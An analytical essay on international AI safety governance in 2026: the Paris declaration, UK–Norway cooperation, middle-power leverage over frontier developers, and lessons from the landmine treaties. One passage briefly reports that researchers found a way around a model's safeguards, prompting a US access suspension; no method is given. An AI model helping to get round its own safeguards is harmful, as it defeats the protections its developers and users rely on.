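The Paris text does not require the governments that had already backed the Call to abandon it. But they did not repeat the request for an institution when they had the chance to do so in front of Britain, Japan and the companies. After the meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to a different forum, the G20, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

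### "Lacks teeth"

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris that advises governments and does technical research, criticised the declaration as toothless. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA (2025) had already promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its backers argued that separate national efforts could not make AI safe without an international agreement. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are things that no developer may do or allow a model to do.

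The criticism is right about enforcement, since the signatories provided for no penalty, deadline or secretariat. The lack of shared limits may matter more. Suppose two of the companies find that their newest models can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. One company delays its release for six months, and the other discloses the risk and releases its model the next day. Both could argue that they had kept the promises they made in Paris, unless a national standard forbade the release. With a shared limit, the second company would have broken its promise, even if nobody could fine it.

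Unenforceable promises can still be modestly useful if somebody keeps track of them. If a signatory runs an internal test in 2027 that it can't stop, critics can quote the commitment its chief executive signed. Legislators can also copy the wording into a bill, and a company would find it awkward to call a duty unworkable after accepting it in public.

The organisers are not known to have answered CeSIA. Macron published his own account on the day of the meeting, before Stanciuc reported the criticism. He wrote that AI posed real risks to collective security and that he had obtained commitments "from all" (*de tous*) on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of risks, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported this in English. Macron's summary is generous, since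 the US Treasury Secretary took part but his government did not sign, and the evaluations will be public only where the findings are not sensitive.

### Britain and Norway

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a joint statement in Oslo. In the text published by the Cabinet Office, they committed to "explore collaboration" in six areas, including computing infrastructure and defence. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on the two governments' available resources.

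On international governance, the ministers want more dialogue to make rules in different places "more complementary and interoperable". They also want to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to support cooperation in international forums, on standards and on helping other countries build expertise. They do not name the initiatives, but the obvious candidates are the Call for Norway and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's G20 plan for the UK.

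Making rules "interoperable" is a different aim from creating a single institution, because each country would still make its own rules. Norway, for example, might accept a British test of a model's hacking ability without repeating it, because both countries had agreed on the settings and on how to report the score. This helps with the Call's second request, on common standards, and could make an institution easier to create, but the ministers did not mention one. The text doesn't refer to the Call, possibly because Britain had not signed it.

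In the more practical part, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a public centre that promotes responsible use of AI, are to share good testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies are also to be involved. Norway has more to learn from the exchange than Britain does, but the British institute depends on companies for early access to models, so it may not be free to share its most sensitive findings.

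### Norway's strategy, and the doubts about it

Norway has also begun work at home. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that by 12 October the government had started on a new strategy for AI and AI safety and had met experts and organisations to get their advice. Officials plan to use the advice partly to follow up the Call. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, welcomed Norway's initiative. Researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.

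The article's headlines also include two doubts, that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology and that Norway risks falling even further behind. Both have some merit in a country of about 5.6 million people with no frontier developer. If Norway alone demanded extra tests, companies might delay releasing their models there, as they might in Canada, leaving Norwegian businesses with older models than their Swedish competitors.

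That is an argument against special Norwegian rules for developers, but a safety strategy can do a lot without them. Norway adopts most of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area, so it can leave much of the regulation of developers to the EU. The government could still take steps that would not put Norway much further behind, such as requiring public hospitals to check for an independent evaluation before they buy a model, training government cybersecurity staff to recognise an intrusion by an AI agent, and appointing a contact for warnings from abroad.

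Norway was also pressing the EU to focus on concrete results in AI, according to a Slovak report of 2 November. Finland signed the Paris Call. At the virtual meeting on 28 October, where Singapore proposed its pilot for sharing incident reports, both countries promised expert talks. It is unclear whether Finland has taken any domestic steps.

France's most recent initiative is about competitiveness. On 2 December Macron's office published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026), which is easy to confuse with the separate text from November. It also announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European research on AI. These efforts may eventually give Europe more say over frontier models, but they fulfil none of the three requests.

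### The three requests in early December

It is unclear whether any signatory has drafted a UN resolution on the institution, proposed a working group to design it, or set aside new money for evaluation in countries without an institute. Neither the Paris Call nor the UK–Norway statement provides for any of these.

| Request | Steps since 21 September | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies: safety protocols, mandatory testing, independent evaluation | Nine companies promised in Paris to disclose risks, support outside evaluation and be able to shut models down | Google and Meta; a legal duty to test in most countries outside the EU; shared limits on risk; a rule on how much access evaluators get |
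| Governments: common standards, shared incident reports, access for every region | Singapore proposed a voluntary reporting pilot; the Paris signatories promised a common evaluation framework and a public repository; Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer work on testing | An agreed definition of a serious incident; a working channel with named contacts; funding for poorer countries |
| UN members: explore an international institution | The Paris signatories saw value in exploring whether a narrower "cooperation mechanism" would help; Britain and Norway want more dialogue on governance | A known draft resolution or working group; a proposal for its members and powers; agreed capability thresholds |

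## What can the signatories do without the United States and China?

The signatories can require tests of any model sold in their markets, as the EU already does, but they can't make an American or Chinese company test a model it keeps in its own country. Carrying out their strongest threats would hurt them about as much as anyone else.

The sceptical argument about the Call has three premises and a conclusion:

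1. Companies in the United States and China build the strongest models.
2. Neither government signed the Call.
3. Rules bind only those who accept them.
4. So the Call cannot change how companies build the strongest models.

The first premise is true. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) checked the two closest candidates outside the United States and China, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Both fell below the frontier, as California's law defines it, on estimated training compute. The second premise is also true, but the Call's first request is to companies, and a company can accept a rule that its government rejects, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris.

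The third premise is the weak one, because it holds for treaties but not for ordinary law. A Japanese carmaker has no vote on German brake standards but must meet them to sell cars in Germany. So the conclusion doesn't follow, at least for models that companies want to sell abroad.

But most of the signatories have not used this power. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, though not the same twenty that signed the Call. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. Governments could close such gaps at home without an international agreement.

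The sceptics have a stronger case when the aim is to stop a technology altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty whose governing council would start with only the United States and China as members, because their participation is "key to any AI agreement". MIRI, the research institute behind the draft, argues that such a treaty could still work if some countries stayed out, provided the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The Call's signatories control only part of that supply chain.

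### The European market

The European Commission controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Threatening to withdraw that access works best for demands that cost developers relatively little, such as testing. A developer that earned $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, would lose $10 billion a year in sales by leaving, so it would not leave to avoid a $20 million evaluation. The threat would do less to enforce an order to hold back its best model for six months, because the company could keep that one model out of Europe and go on selling the others there.

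In a dispute, Europeans would get products late or not at all. In 2024 Apple and Meta held AI products back from the EU and blamed its rules. Washington could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and in December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law on online platforms, from entering the country.

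In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht predicts that the EU will give way under this kind of pressure. He argues that a frontier developer can enlist the US government to help it avoid any rule that becomes too annoying. He wrote in January 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real test of his prediction.

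Even successful enforcement might change little outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. The first is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the fuller risk assessment only for Europe, which costs little because the expensive part is building the model. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that signed it.

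I think both are partly right, depending on how the company responds to an evaluation. If it retrains the model to remove a dangerous ability, everyone gets the safer version, but if it adds a filter that blocks certain requests, it can switch the filter off for customers elsewhere. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and has not promised to follow it anywhere.

### Dutch machines and Nordic power

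The signatories' most dramatic threat would be to stop exports of the machines that print advanced chips. ASML makes them, and the Dutch government licenses their export. Germany, another signatory, is home to the companies that supply the machines' mirrors and lasers.

But an embargo would act slowly. If a chipmaker had 100 machines and planned to add 15 in a year, it would end the year with 100 instead of 115, about 13 percent fewer than planned. Every AI chip already in a data centre would keep running. Cutting off spare parts and maintenance would hurt sooner. The first companies hurt would be ASML's largest customers, in Taiwan and South Korea, rather than the American AI companies. The United States could respond by blocking the supply of parts to ASML, whose subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light sources.

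The Dutch have blocked ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China since 2019, at Washington's urging. Using the same controls against the United States would be a far bigger step, and Leicht calls using chip supply-chain leverage to halt AI development "economically suicidal". The threat might still be useful if the Dutch never have to carry it out, for instance to persuade Washington not to cut off their access to models.

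Signatories could also apply milder pressure through their control of sites and electricity for data centres. The United Arab Emirates has land, money and gas, and American companies are helping to build one of the world's largest data centre campuses in Abu Dhabi. Norway, Finland, Iceland and Denmark offer cool weather and relatively clean power. Each government decides on permits and grid connections, so it could make them conditional on inspections or incident reports. But the US government licenses the chips that go to the Emirates, and a data centre without chips would give the Emirates little influence. A company that disliked Norway's terms could build in Texas, or in Sweden, which did not sign the September call.

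The host government has more bargaining power once the company has built the site, because the company cannot move infrastructure such as a substation. But a host that changes the terms afterwards may not get a second data centre. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, opposes the idea that Europe should offer American companies permits, tax breaks and energy subsidies in return for access to their models, because she expects this to deepen Europe's dependence. A government could avoid some of that dependence by asking for inspections instead of access, but only if it is willing to lose the investment.

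### Buyers and researchers

Public purchasing is the least politically risky option. Ministries, hospitals and city councils already write conditions into their contracts, and they could refuse to buy any model that has not been independently evaluated. They would have fewer models to choose from and might have to use an older one for a few months. A company could refuse to bid, or the US government could complain of discrimination, but the complaint would be weak if European and Canadian suppliers had to meet the same condition.

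Governments have shown they will accept some inconvenience. AP reported in June that France had begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service. Replacing a frontier model would be harder because there may be no domestic equivalent. Government purchasing can also reward careful companies, but it can't stop a careless one from selling to everybody else.

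Nobody controls research talent in the same way. Democracies can't forbid their scientists to take jobs in San Francisco or match the pay there, but they can offer visas, computing time and interesting public work. Recruiting 20 good evaluators would not slow an American company, but it would let a government check the company's claims about what a model can do. The June order also gave foreign researchers in California a reason to think about where they worked, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

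### Eighteen days in June

That order showed how quickly the United States can put pressure on other countries. In early June, Anthropic was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but less than two weeks later they had lost that access.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model built on Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the Commerce Department acted within about a day. The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United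 States, from using either model, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without a similar technique. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government never published its evidence. The legal basis was also doubtful. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointing out that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

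The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company promised to look for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In less than three weeks, one American department had obtained promises quite similar to those twenty countries would ask for in September.

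Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but this did not protect Britons from losing access along with everybody else.

The order also hurt American customers, who had good reason to demand a quick end to it. Foreigners may lose this protection if companies learn to verify nationality, because Washington could then cut them off without affecting Americans and would face much less political opposition.

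### What happened with landmines and cluster munitions

Middle powers have made rules without the great powers before. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. Norway, with Jonas Gahr Støre as foreign minister, then started the process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Petrova notes in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* that the United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties.

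There is good evidence that states outside the landmine treaty also changed their behaviour. Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015) found widespread changes among both members and non-members, including the United States. According to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States never joined but produced no new mines, used them in only one incident (in Afghanistan in 2002), and gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. It also transferred no mines until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. By June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) counted fewer than a dozen states outside the treaty that still made mines or insisted on the right to.

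The United States moved toward the mine ban partly out of embarrassment. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and American politicians used the gap between what officials said about civilian suffering and what the military did. Officials who had conceded that mines were a humanitarian problem found it harder to defend further exceptions. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the ban.

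The treaty doesn't fully explain American restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Mines had also become less important to an army with precise weapons, so it gave up little by restricting them. The restrictions were also reversible. Biden restored a near-total ban in 2022, but in December 2025 the Pentagon lifted the general prohibition again, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington.

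Treaties can also lose members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Three of the five signed the Call, including the country that started it. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

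The evidence of influence on outsiders is weaker for cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, after several European investors sold their shares in the company. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of cluster munitions from its stockpile.

Norway's state oil fund was among the investors that excluded Textron, and selling those shares cost it almost nothing. The fund is worth roughly $2 trillion and also owns shares in most of the big American technology companies. These holdings are a possible means of pressure, but in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because the government feared that the rules could force it to sell companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

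### Why AI is a harder case

The United States and China also have much more to lose by limiting frontier AI than by giving up landmines, because both expect frontier AI to determine who is richer and better armed. An army can manage without landmines, and even so, five countries that had given them up reversed that decision when they felt threatened.

The states that banned landmines also destroyed millions from their own stockpiles, so the treaty was useful from the start regardless of what the United States did. The Call's signatories, by contrast, have no frontier models to test or withdraw.

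Landmines and the injuries they cause are easy to recognise, and photographs of amputees greatly helped the campaign to ban them. A data centre carrying out an unsafe training run looks like any other working data centre. A testing rule is also more complicated than the total ban that landmine campaigners could ask for, because somebody has to decide which tests a model must pass.

Testing by most developers would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, even if one developer refused to test. In an example with invented figures, each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of releasing a disastrous model if it does no proper tests and a 2 percent chance if it does. If none of them test, the chance of at least one disaster is about 41 percent. If all five test, it falls to 10 percent. If only four do, it is 17 percent, and the one that refuses accounts for more than half of that remaining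 risk.

Embarrassment may work better on AI companies than it did on the Pentagon. There are only a few of them, they recruit and sell worldwide, and their executives have publicly said that the technology is dangerous and that outsiders should test it. But the companies can respond to that pressure by accepting tests while refusing to let anyone act on the results.

Middle powers also have to expect retaliation. Bower's book on treaties without the great powers covers the International Criminal Court as well as the mine ban, according to a review in E-International Relations. On the day the leaders published the Call, The Hague Insider reported that the United States was preparing what could be its most sweeping sanctions yet against the court.

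### What to use the leverage for

Recent papers on middle powers and AI disagree more about how these countries should use their leverage than about how much they have. One hopeful paper, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises.

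*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the best case for supply-chain leverage. They sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and by how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, Washington has strong reasons to restrict access, and a country that makes something the AI industry can't do without is in the best position to resist. They find that making such a product is valuable in almost every future. The writer guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that allies pool this leverage.

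If the gap is narrow, a cut-off like June's matters much less, because a Canadian bank or a Kenyan hospital can switch to an open model. But a narrow gap would also be a problem for the Call, because tests before release protect people least when dangerous abilities soon become available in models that anyone can download and alter.

Most of this hopeful work is about keeping access to AI, whereas the Call is about making it safe. A government can seldom use the same threat for both. If the Netherlands gets Washington to guarantee access to the next Mythos in return for a reliable supply of chipmaking machines, it has little left to offer for inspections of how Anthropic built the model. This is Leicht's main reason for doubt. He thinks that safety advocates ask middle powers to spend scarce leverage on the world's behalf, that Washington will never let other countries dictate its AI policy,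 and that trying to do so makes Americans more hostile to safety rules. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries should instead compete at putting AI to good use.

Leicht is persuasive about treaties that would restrain the United States against its will, but less so about modest testing rules, which the leading companies mostly say they accept and which would use up little leverage. Some Americans want a similar system. Rasser proposes a US agency to review the security of frontier models, with a path towards recognising allies' reviews. Allies with competent evaluators of their own would be better placed to join such a system.

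Leicht also recommends preparing for the harm that other countries' models may do, which requires no permission from Washington or Beijing. Governments could pay to find and repair flaws in hospital and power-grid software before an AI agent finds them, and fund defences against engineered diseases. The leaders did not ask for any of this in the Call, though it is the part of the problem they control most.
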